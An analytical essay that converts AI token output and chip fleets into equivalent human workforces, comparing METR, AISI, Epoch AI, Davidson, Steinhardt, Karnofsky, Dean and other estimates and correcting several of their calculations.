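How much work a person does in an hour is uncertain. METR compares its testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. If someone familiar with the code is twice as fast, the estimated number of workers halves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would move the models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

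The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.

These token counts may include what an agent reads as well as what it writes. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens account for most of the cost of coding agents, and that token use varies widely even between runs of the same problem. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents converted neuroscience datasets for reuse, and a typical run of Claude Code with one detailed prompt used 12 million tokens in 56 minutes. At 100 tokens a second, a single session would write only 336,000 tokens in that time, so the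 agent must have read nearly all of the 12 million.

Dividing a cluster's output tokens by an agent's total tokens, which include input, can make the workforce look tens of times too small. Epoch AI prices all of GPT-5's tokens as output. If many were input, the range of 11,000 to 108,000 workers is too low.

### What newer agents use

The best recent data on tokens per task comes from *More compute, more capability*, a paper by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, it compares the fewest tokens any agent needed with the time a skilled person takes. The token count rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. If the exponent is 1, an hour of human work takes the same number of tokens however long the task is. If it is 0.7, an eight-hour task takes only 4.3 times as many tokens as a one-hour task,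 or about half as many per hour.

AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. These figures are rough, since an exponent of 1 or less implies that a 40-hour week takes at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour. A simulated network attack called The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per expert hour.

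That is more than Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. But the tasks differ and AISI counts all tokens consumed, so the higher figure doesn't mean that newer models are less efficient. AISI also found that newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens than older ones, though they do worse on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two reasons a model may use more tokens per task. If the model uses ten times as many tokens because the task is ten times as long, the number needed to match an hour of human work stays the same. If it uses ten times as many to succeed at a task it would otherwise fail, matching an hour of human work takes more tokens, so the same chips can do the work of fewer people. Redwood Research expects token use to grow in proportion to task length at first, then much faster as a model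 nears the limit of its ability.

Models can complete longer tasks when they are allowed more tokens. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. The limit rose 20-fold and task length roughly sevenfold, though many attempts finish well before they reach the limit.

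Longer reasoning has a similar effect. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, found that 18 of 19 models scored higher at their highest reasoning setting than at their lowest. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved 66.4% of tasks at the highest setting, for $0.77 an attempt. Averaged over low, middle and high settings, it solved 58.8% for $0.56. The cost per solved task was about $1.16 at the highest setting and $0.95 on average. A fixed budget would buy about 18% fewer solved tasks at the highest setting, but they would include some that the model fails with less reasoning.

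Sometimes the extra tokens don't improve results. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how quickly agents operate a computer, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on the OSWorld benchmark with both low and medium reasoning. Medium reasoning took 250 seconds per task, compared with 127 for low, and cost about twice as much. AISI found the largest gains where agents can check their own work, as in programming, and little gain where feedback is weak. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million.

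### Computation in the brain

The brain anchor uses an estimate of the brain's computation instead of a token count. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. One of his methods multiplies the number of signals crossing the brain's synapses each second by the number of operations needed to reproduce each signal's effect. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the estimate for one brain is uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

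Llama 3.1 405B uses 810 billion FLOP per token, so generating a million tokens a second takes 8.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That equals 810 brains working around the clock, or about 2,400 people working eight-hour days. Counting the chips' peak speed instead would give about 39,000 full-time workers, because the cluster has 12,850 H100s and each can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, nearly the same as one brain.

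Carlsmith's estimate is useful for forecasting an AI system that nobody has built, which is how Cotra used brain computation. It is a weak guide to an existing model because it depends on the brain rather than on what the model can do. A copy of Llama writing 10 tokens a second uses less than 1% of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A model would need 50 trillion active parameters to use all of it at that speed, and much smaller models already do work that takes people hours.

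The brain-based estimate should also use the same working day as the other conversions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips are equivalent to about 100,000 workers based on the brain's computing power, and 7 million based on tokens. But it assumes that brains run 24 hours a day in the first estimate and that people work eight hours a day in the second. Using eight-hour days for both shrinks the gap from about 60-fold to 20-fold.

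### The price of an hour's work

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, at $10 per million output tokens, does an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, while the engineer costs $50 to $100. At that token price, a million tokens a second would sell for $36,000 an hour, close to the cost of renting the cluster, which is about $32,000 an hour at $2.50 per chip. Dividing $36,000 by Epoch AI's hourly cost gives 3,600 to 36,000 hours of work every hour. This is equivalent to the same 11,000 to 108,000 full-time workers as before, because the cost comes from the same token counts.

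Ord used a METR chart of time horizons at different levels of spending in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* The lowest cost per hour of human work ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Costs rose steeply near the limit of each model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer. At GPT-5's costs, $36,000 an hour would pay for only 900 to 8,300 full-time workers.

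Ord's figures for GPT-5 are probably too high. He warns that METR seems to have estimated some OpenAI prices from those of o1, an older and more expensive model. He also divides the spending limit by the time horizon, but the limit has to cover the longest and most expensive tasks the model solves. An ordinary task at the horizon can cost much less.

Newer benchmarks report actual spending, though many don't record how long the tasks take people. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested models on long AI research tasks, taking the best of three attempts. Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at an average cost of $89.90 per task, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. On the same budget, a developer could attempt more than five times as many tasks with GPT-5.5 and lose little quality.

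### One output, several workforces

The table converts the same million tokens a second in each of these ways.

| Conversion | Tokens per eight-hour day | Full-time workers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Typing, 52 words a minute | 33,000 | 2.6 million |
| Inner speech, 100 tokens a minute | 48,000 | 1.8 million |
| Reading, 238 words a minute | 152,000 | 570,000 |
| Thinking, 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 360,000 |
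| GPT-5's tokens on METR's tasks | 800,000–8 million | 11,000–108,000 |
| GPT-5's cost, from Ord | – | 900–8,300 |
| Brain computation, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | – | 2,400 |

The highest estimate is nearly 3,000 times the lowest. The conversion based on METR's tasks deserves the most weight, because it is the only one that starts from finished work and doesn't depend on uncertain prices. It implies that each of the 100,000 copies, running day and night, does the work of between a tenth of a person and one person. The main reasons the true figure could be higher or lower are, respectively, that some of GPT-5's tokens were probably input and that most jobs are messier than METR's tasks.

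### Hours, speed, failures and checking

A copy can work 24 hours a day, three times as long as a person who works eight. A person who works 230 days a year works about 1,840 hours, while a copy could work 8,760, or 4.8 times as many. The table already includes the factor of three, because it divides a full day of the cluster's output by eight hours of a person's. Only an estimate that treats one copy as one person at work still has to be multiplied by three.

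Speed is even easier to count twice. The cluster could produce the same total output with 100,000 copies at 10 tokens a second or 10,000 copies at 100. Multiplying the 100,000 copies by ten because models can run at 100 tokens a second would count work that the chips can't do. Multiplying Amodei's "millions of instances" by their speed is valid only if the chips could run that many copies at that speed.

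Fast copies finish some work sooner. METR points out that a thousand one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or copies could each take one. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide because each fix can reveal a new problem, so adding slow copies may not help much. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

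Failed attempts increase the number of tokens needed for each useful result. If an attempt uses c tokens and succeeds with probability p, and someone can recognise a success, each success takes c/p tokens on average. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents wrote training tasks for other models, and each usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, including the cost of rejected ones. Conversions based only on successful runs, such as AISI's fewest tokens per task, still need to be adjusted for failures.

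The formula assumes that failures are random, but often they aren't. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed tasks half the time, one attempt solves half of all the tasks. If failures were random, a second attempt would raise that to 75%. With METR's pattern, a second attempt raises it only to 58%, and further attempts can't raise it above 67%. Requiring higher reliability also limits a model to shorter tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% success, but only about 30 minutes at 80%.

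People may also have to check the results. In its evaluation of that model, METR estimated that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. At that rate, one reviewer could keep up with fewer than ten human-equivalent workers, so 100,000 such workers would need more than 10,000 reviewers. Work that software can check, such as a formal proof, needs much less human review.

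### Skills that the model lacks

All these conversions assume the model can do the task. METR (2026) defines the cost of reaching a given score as the lowest spending at which a model achieves it. If the model's score levels off below the target, no amount of spending will reach it, so no number of tokens equals one worker.

METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people spent roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. METR gave the agents up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimised record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and running a thousand more copies would have multiplied the cost with little reason to expect any. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

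*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at planning and running experiments. On four tasks, a later model, Opus 5.5, consistently did better than the experts at lower total cost, counting chip time and $119 an hour for the experts. Converting tokens into human workers can therefore be meaningful for a new model even if it made no sense for the model's predecessor.

Models still fall short on some tasks in the most recent tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical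 arguments.

Most jobs include some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. If a model can do the tasks that fill 80% of the hours in a job, a person can spend all their time on the remaining 20% and get through up to five times as much work. Running more copies doesn't raise output beyond that point, even if there is enough compute for them.

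## Published estimates that start from the training run

The best-known estimates of a future AI workforce mostly count one running copy as one worker and focus on compute. Holden Karnofsky, Tom Davidson and Jacob Steinhardt each divided the compute needed to train a model by the compute needed to run it. Davidson's figure for GPT-4 is about 95,000 copy-years, while Karnofsky's figure for the first human-level AI is over 300 million.

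### From a brain and from a language model

Karnofsky explains his estimate of several hundred million copies in a footnote to his Cold Takes post. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running it takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, enough to run about 317 million copies for a year.

Both inputs come from Cotra's report, but the compute needed to run each copy is a tenth of her central estimate, and the training compute is ten times what she expected to be available in 2036. Using her central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy would cut the result to 32 million. Karnofsky says that using central estimates throughout would strengthen his argument, because human-level AI would then arrive later.

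The two inputs, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run each copy and 10³⁰ FLOP to train the model, are mismatched for a language model. At 10 tokens a second, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough to run a model with 5 trillion active parameters. Using 10³⁰ FLOP to train that model would take 33 quadrillion tokens, about 18 times as many as the Chinchilla rule recommends for that much compute. A model that followed the rule would be larger, and its training compute could run only about 17 million copies for a year.

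In Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), Davidson said that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it. He assumed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training over 115 days, which requires 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. OpenAI hadn't published the model's size, so he used the Chinchilla rule to infer 500 billion parameters. At that size, each token takes 10¹² FLOP, so the cluster can generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. In the interview he gave the speed as 10 words a second, which would reduce the count to about 225,000.

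Davidson assumed that parameters and data would each grow tenfold for GPT-5 and tenfold again for GPT-6. Each step takes 100 times the compute and raises the number of copies tenfold, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

In a talk at Anthropic that month, Davidson gave the example of a future AI able to do all of a lab's research. The chips used to train it could run 40 million forward passes a second. Even after his thousandfold reduction for early systems, the chips would do the work of 40,000 researchers. Davidson considered this a dramatic increase over the hundreds of people then working on frontier models.

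In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, used the same approach to forecast the language models of 2030. He started with GPT-3, whose training compute was enough for about 900 billion forward passes. At 500 tokens a minute, his estimate of the speed of human thought, that is about 3,400 years of work.

He then combined two forecasts to get 10²⁸ FLOP for a 2030 training run, 33,000 times as much as GPT-3's. Under the square-root rule, this raises the amount of work 180-fold. He multiplied by another four because GPT-3 was too large for its training budget, which brought the total to 2.5 million years. He thought a shortage of good text could limit the 180-fold rise to 8-fold, while training on text written by models could push it to 300-fold. He settled on 100-fold and gave a final estimate of 1.8 million years, with a middle-half range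 of 400,000 to 10 million. Replacing 180 with 100 gives 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with the range.

Steinhardt made a larger mistake when he accounted for speed. He expected the 2030 model to work five times as fast as a person, and concluded that it could finish the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. But the work uses as much compute as the training run did, so it would take the same cluster as long as training took, however fast each copy runs. Elsewhere in the post he assumes that training takes up to 1.2 years. A cluster that trained the model in 1.2 years could run 1.5 million copies at human speed or 300,000 at five times human speed. Finishing the work in 2.4 months would take six times as many chips.

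He also considered making each copy another 25 times faster, which would cut total output by four fifths. By his rule, this would reduce 1.8 million copies to 14,400, but he gave 360,000, an error that Davidson later spotted.

### The same estimates in common units

The table converts these estimates into copy-years and into copies running at once, assuming every training run lasts 100 days. Davidson's copies generate 10 tokens a second and Steinhardt's generate about 8.3.

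| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP/s) | Copy-years | Copies at once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10¹³ | 95,000 | 350,000 |
| Davidson, projected GPT-5 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 950,000 | 3.5 million |
| Steinhardt, 2030 model | 10²⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 million | 6.6 million |
| Davidson, projected GPT-6 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 9.5 million | 35 million |
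| Karnofsky, human-level AI | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million | 1.2 billion |

Davidson and Steinhardt largely agree. Steinhardt guessed that GPT-4's training compute could run enough copies to do 130,000 years of work, and Davidson's inputs give about 114,000 at Steinhardt's speed. Karnofsky's result is 33 times Davidson's for GPT-6 because he assumes about three times the training compute and a tenth of the compute to run each copy. Steinhardt also noticed this gap. He scaled his own estimate up to 10³⁰ FLOP and got 18 million copy-years, close to the 17 million that the Chinchilla rule gives.

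Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds contains a much higher number, for a case in which training takes 10³⁶ FLOP, a million times as much as in Karnofsky's estimate, and each copy runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The same division gives about 3 trillion copies running for a year.

### Amodei's millions of instances

Amodei gives no calculation for his "millions of instances" and says only that the number matches the cluster sizes expected by about 2027. When he first made the claim, in an October 2024 essay, he explained only his estimate of the models' speed. He wrote that models could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20, which he considered 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expected larger models to run more slowly and better chips to speed them up, and said the two effects had roughly cancelled out so far.

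His number is plausible if FLOP is the only limit. If a page has 500 words, writing one in 20 seconds takes about 33 tokens a second. Extrapolating Epoch AI's 2024 projections gives 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest training run of 2027. A developer who used that much compute over 100 days and followed the Chinchilla rule could run about 1.2 million copies at 33 tokens a second. Training a smaller model on more text would raise the count to several million, though memory limits would lower it again.

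The speed is harder to interpret because it depends on which human activity is used for comparison. Writing 500 words in 20 seconds is about 29 times as fast as a person types, but only four times as fast as the 380 words a minute that Steinhardt uses for human thought. The 1.2 million copies would therefore match 35 million people typing or about 5 million thinking.

### A fixed ratio means fixed training data

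In a November 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, participants in an AI safety course run by BlueDot Impact tried to estimate the first population of artificial general intelligences (AGIs). They defined AGI as AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can. They extended Epoch AI's projections of training compute and assumed that training runs last 100 days. They converted tokens into workers at several human speeds, from 1.16 tokens a second for typing to 13.33 for Davidson's 10 words a second. Their methods give very different results for 2030.

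| Method | Main assumption | AGIs in 2030 |
|---|---|---:|
| Fixed ratio | Training-to-inference ratio stays at GPT-3's 900 billion tokens | 7,814–90,234 |
| Brain | One AGI needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 22 million |
| Chips | 102 million H100-equivalents run a model 100 times GPT-4's size | 20–225 million |
| Flat cost | Each token takes as much compute as with GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |

The fixed-ratio result is so low because it assumes that developers will train every future model on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The ratio is three times the number of training tokens, and the estimate keeps it at 900 billion. No developer would train a model this way with the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that the group assumed for 2030, because the model would need about 110 quadrillion parameters, over 600,000 times as many as GPT-3, to use up that compute.

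The group noticed that this method gives the same population for a training run of any size, and called it their least appealing approach. They expected training data to grow, and wrongly inferred that training would have to use less compute per token relative to inference. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference for models of any size, so a fixed ratio of total training compute to inference compute per token implies a fixed amount of training data.

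With the same compute, the Chinchilla rule calls for about 816 trillion training tokens, 2,700 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. The estimate then becomes 21 million to 245 million copies, almost the same as in the chip method. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the chip method also uses the Chinchilla rule to set the size of the 2030 model.

The post also gives the wrong ratio for GPT-4. Dividing 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training by 3.52 × 10¹² FLOP per token gives about 6 trillion tokens, not 59.7 billion. The post's populations, from 51,800 to 595,258, are still correct for these inputs, because the group calculated them directly from the cluster's speed. But 6 trillion is too low for GPT-4, a sparse model that doesn't use all 1.76 trillion parameters for every token. If 10% of them are active, as the group also considered, the ratio is about 60 trillion. According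 to an unconfirmed leak, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which would make the ratio 39 trillion. Davidson's inputs imply 30 trillion.

The flat-cost method starts from ChatGPT's use instead of a training cluster. The group estimated that 26 million daily users each made 15 requests and received 2,000 tokens per reply, or about 9 million tokens a second in total. At Davidson's speed, that is 675,000 copies of GPT-4. They then multiplied this number by the growth in training compute, about 9,000-fold by 2030. The starting number therefore reflects demand on OpenAI's serving chips, and that demand could be higher or lower than what the training cluster could supply.

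Finally, the group allowed for AGIs that need more tokens than a person to do the same work. They gave a model that needs ten times as many tokens a "capabilities per token" of 0.1, and wrote:

population = compute ÷ (inference per AGI × capabilities per token)

This is inverted, because dividing by 0.1 makes the population ten times as large when it should be a tenth as large. The compute should be multiplied by capabilities per token. The tables apply it correctly. At 0.1, the chip-based population at reading speed falls from 49.5 million to 4.95 million. The flat-cost figures in the same table use Davidson's speed instead of reading speed, so they are too low by a factor of 2.5.

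The post concludes that the first AGI population will probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions. Without the fixed-ratio method, every estimate for 2030 is at least about 20 million, unless AGIs need many more tokens than people. The simple average of all the estimates, 2.8 billion, is no better a guide, because it mixes different years and is dominated by the flat-cost results. The group recommended choosing a year instead. They also suggested multiplying by 24, but this includes a factor of four for several AGI projects, so the result no longer describes one developer's workforce.

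### Would a developer be limited to its own chips?

The group considered counting chips beyond the developer's own but decided against it for two reasons. Companies competing to build AGI would also compete for chips, so a company that succeeded couldn't easily get more. A government that succeeded would probably keep its system on secure hardware.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the post. He argued that a company whose AI could do any remote job could turn rented computing power directly into revenue, so it could outbid all other cloud customers and use the income to rent more, until its AI was running on most of the world's chips. If two such companies bid against each other, the chips would run AGIs whichever company won. Byrnes accepted that fear of theft might lead a government or company to use only its own servers, but he expected that period to last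 only a few months unless the developer quickly used its AI to change the situation permanently.

Byrnes is right that competition between AGI developers affects who owns the copies much more than how many there are. But his argument requires AI that can fully replace remote workers, since a model that still needs people for part of each job earns less from each additional chip. Acquiring more compute would also take time, because providers have already committed much of their capacity to other customers and the company needs revenue before it can outbid them. The training compute is therefore a reasonable basis for estimating the number of copies in the first weeks, but the estimate would soon become too low if the AI were as capable as Byrnes assumes.

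### How the GPT-5 and GPT-6 projections turned out

Davidson had assumed that GPT-5 would use 100 times GPT-4's training compute. The model OpenAI released in August 2025 (Goldman, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, 2025) used far less than that, and even Grok 4 used only about 24 times as much as GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI got better results by putting more effort into post-training, the stages after the initial training on text. These methods probably weren't ready to use at GPT-4.5's scale, and competition gave OpenAI little time to wait. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute overall when experiments are included.

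GPT-5 was probably also much smaller than the 5 trillion parameters Davidson's assumptions imply. OpenAI charged the same price per output token for it as for GPT-4o, which Erdil estimated at around 200 billion parameters. If GPT-5 had 200 billion active parameters and took two to ten times GPT-4's training compute over 100 days, its cluster could run 1.2 million to 6 million copies if FLOP were the only limit. Davidson's figures for compute and size were both probably more than ten times too high, but the two errors largely cancel out, so his estimate of 3 million copies falls within that range.

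GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Davidson's assumptions imply that GPT-6 would have 50 trillion parameters and be trained on a quadrillion tokens, using 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the largest training runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, the amount he had assigned to GPT-5.

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6's size or the amount of data it used, but 50 trillion active parameters is very unlikely. The LifeArchitect.ai page *GPT-6* quotes SemiAnalysis in August 2026 on "future 10–20 trillion parameter models". In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov speculated that Google and Anthropic might have flagship models with tens of trillions of total, not active, parameters around the end of 2026, thanks to new Google chips with much more memory.

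Davidson's estimate of 30 million copies could still be about right if FLOP is the only limit considered. A cluster that delivered 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days could run that many copies of a model with about 580 billion active parameters, with each copy generating 10 tokens a second.

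## Published estimates that start from chip fleets, and why the figures differ

An estimate that starts from a fleet of chips needs no information about how a developer trained the model. It has three inputs:

workers = number of chips × tokens a second per chip ÷ tokens a second per worker

The published results range from 100,000 workers for OpenAI in 2025 to almost 2 billion agents worldwide by the end of 2027.

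### The chips of one company

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) produced Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers. Working from press reports, they estimated that OpenAI's fleet had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, and that 44% of it, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, ran models for users. They assumed 5–30% utilisation and 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which gives about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. They guessed that GPT-5 has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, so a token would take 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP and the chips could process roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

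Denain and colleagues also estimated the number of tokens from ChatGPT's traffic. Users were sending about 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. At 4,000 tokens a message, that comes to 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter of that for software that calls the model directly brings the total to 20 trillion. Although this method measures demand and the first measures capacity, they blended the two and got a median of 19 trillion.

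DeepSeek's serving figures suggest this is about right. At its average of 1,070 output tokens a second per chip, 480,000 chips running a model with 37 billion active parameters would generate 44 trillion tokens a day. If output falls in proportion to model size, they would generate 19 trillion a day running one with about 86 billion, which is within the range for GPT-5.

The conversion into workers is much less certain. Nineteen trillion tokens a day match 80 million people at the speed of human thought, or 2.4 million to 24 million at the rate GPT-5 uses tokens on METR's tasks. Denain and colleagues combined the two conversions into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The thinking-speed conversion seems to have had little effect on that median, which is close to the middle of the METR range. But the article's subtitle gives "tens of millions", and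 its text describes the brain-based figure of 100,000 as about 500 times smaller, although 7 million is only 70 times as large. Weighting the two conversions equally would give about 25 million. The 7 million figure is better because it rests mainly on METR's tasks.

OpenAI's fleet soon grew larger than the estimate assumed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts it at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. With the same share of the fleet used for inference, the estimate would rise from 7 million workers to about 11 million.

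Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, counted a small share of a much larger fleet. He wrote the forecast for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during that year. By the last quarter of 2027, the leading company in his forecast has 15 million H100-equivalents. It uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments, because Dean expected research labour to be plentiful by then and chips for experiments to be scarce.

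Dean calculated the number of copies from memory and bandwidth. He imagined a specialised inference chip with 100 times the computing power of an H100, 200 times its bandwidth and 17.8 TB of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would take up 5 TB. Setting aside some memory for other uses left 11 TB for caches, which he said was enough for 440 sessions of 20,000 tokens. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. If each instance of the model were instead spread over ten chips and served only ten sessions, the same chips would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second, making each copy 30 times as fast but cutting total output to about a fifteenth.

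The 440 sessions fit only if each cache is about a tenth of the uncompressed size implied by Dean's model dimensions. Reductions this large are normal. Llama 3.1's design, for example, makes its cache 16 times smaller.

The forecast gives two different results for the end of 2027. Its summary gives about a million copies at 500 words a second, which Dean equates with 50 times the speed of human thought. His detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, or about 32 times human speed. If each cache is 25 GB, the copies in the table would use 90% of the bandwidth of the company's 10,000 inference chips just to read their caches, and the copies in the summary would need more than twice the available bandwidth. Dean expected the model to shrink to 2 trillion parameters by then, so its caches could be small enough for the summary's copies to run within that bandwidth, but his calculation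 better supports the table's lower estimate.

Either way, the equivalent human workforce is much larger than the number of copies. A million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much work as 50 million people thinking day and night, or 150 million working eight-hour days. The table's figures imply about 58 million full-time workers.

Dean's chip forecast has held up well so far. He expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports over 15 million in January 2026. He expected the leading company to average a million during 2025, which fits OpenAI's growth from 386,000 to 1.7 million. His prediction that models would shrink fivefold in 2027 while becoming far more capable is more speculative, because it depends on the rest of the scenario, but it has little effect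 on the result. In the second quarter of 2027, before the model shrinks, the company in his scenario gets 116 million tokens a second from 6,000 chips. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce 193 million, a quarter less than the 258 million in his table for the end of the year.

### Chips across the industry

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a larger estimate in *Situational Awareness* (2024) of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon afterwards running at more than ten times human speed. *Counting AGIs*, the BlueDot group's post, quotes this estimate alongside Davidson's and Amodei's.

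Aschenbrenner expected fleets of tens of millions of GPUs by about 2027, but didn't specify who would own them. He assumed that a GPU costs a dollar an hour and that a dollar buys 33,000 tokens, roughly GPT-4's price. Efficiency gains had kept prices about level as models improved, and he expected this to continue. On these assumptions, the fleet would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person whose inner speech runs at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour, so the fleet would match about 200 million people working day and night. Reserving half the chips for experiments would leave the equivalent of about 100 million people.

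Using prices this way implies that each GPU writes only 9 tokens a second, while the estimate for OpenAI implies about 460 for each H100-equivalent. A price of a dollar an hour suggests older chips, but they would explain only about a threefold difference. On the other hand, Aschenbrenner's worker needs only 48,000 tokens for eight hours of work, compared with 2.7 million in the estimate for OpenAI.

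These two differences nearly cancel out, largely by luck. Aschenbrenner gets between five and six round-the-clock workers from each GPU, and Denain and colleagues get about five from each H100-equivalent. His total is larger mainly because he counts about 30 times as many chips, so it is a reasonable estimate for a fleet of that size.

The highest count from actual serving data comes from Li's 2026 report, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* AI chips need HBM, a very fast stacked memory, and its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. According to Li and Bye's summary, Li projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027, converted them into GB300-equivalents and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. Each agent counts as one copy.

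Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates 33 million to 171 million agents for frontier models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 million to 60 million for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the lowest and highest of the five models Li considered. To convert agents into full-time workers, Li and Bye multiply the number of agents by 4.2, because an agent can run all 168 hours of the week and a person works 40.

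If Li used a figure close to Mujtaba's 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents per GB300, the fleet needed to run 1.9 billion agents is about 33 million GB300-equivalents, which have the same 8-bit FLOP/s as 83 million H100s. Dean projected that manufacturers would produce 96 million H100-equivalents over the same three years. The two forecasts are close, but both treat memory as a main constraint on production, so they could be wrong for the same reason.

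At the start of 2026, the world had the equivalent of only about 15 million H100s, so most of those chips didn't exist yet. Delays in building data centres could also keep finished chips out of use beyond 2027.

The frontier estimate is between one and five agents per GB300-equivalent, far fewer than the 57.5 for DeepSeek. The frontier figures may be based partly on prices, since outsiders can't benchmark closed models on their own chips, and Epoch AI lists the cost of an agent-hour among Li's inputs, along with HBM supply and serving benchmarks. If so, they are probably too low, because prices include the developer's profit. The DeepSeek figure is more likely to be too high, because it applies a result from a well-tuned NVIDIA system to all the chips that the memory could supply.

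No single developer would have all these agents. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A developer with that share of Li's fleet could run about 4 million to 19 million frontier agents.

### The estimates side by side

The table includes the estimates that start from a training run. "Copies" in the fifth column means the author treated each copy as one worker, or counted copies without converting them.

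| Estimate | Compute counted | Year | Compute or price per token | Tokens per eight-hour worker | Speed of each copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | Training cluster, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2023 | 10¹² FLOP | Copies | 10 words/s | 300,000 copies |
| Davidson, GPT-6 | Training cluster, 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Not given | 10¹⁴ FLOP | Copies | 10 words/s | 30 million copies |
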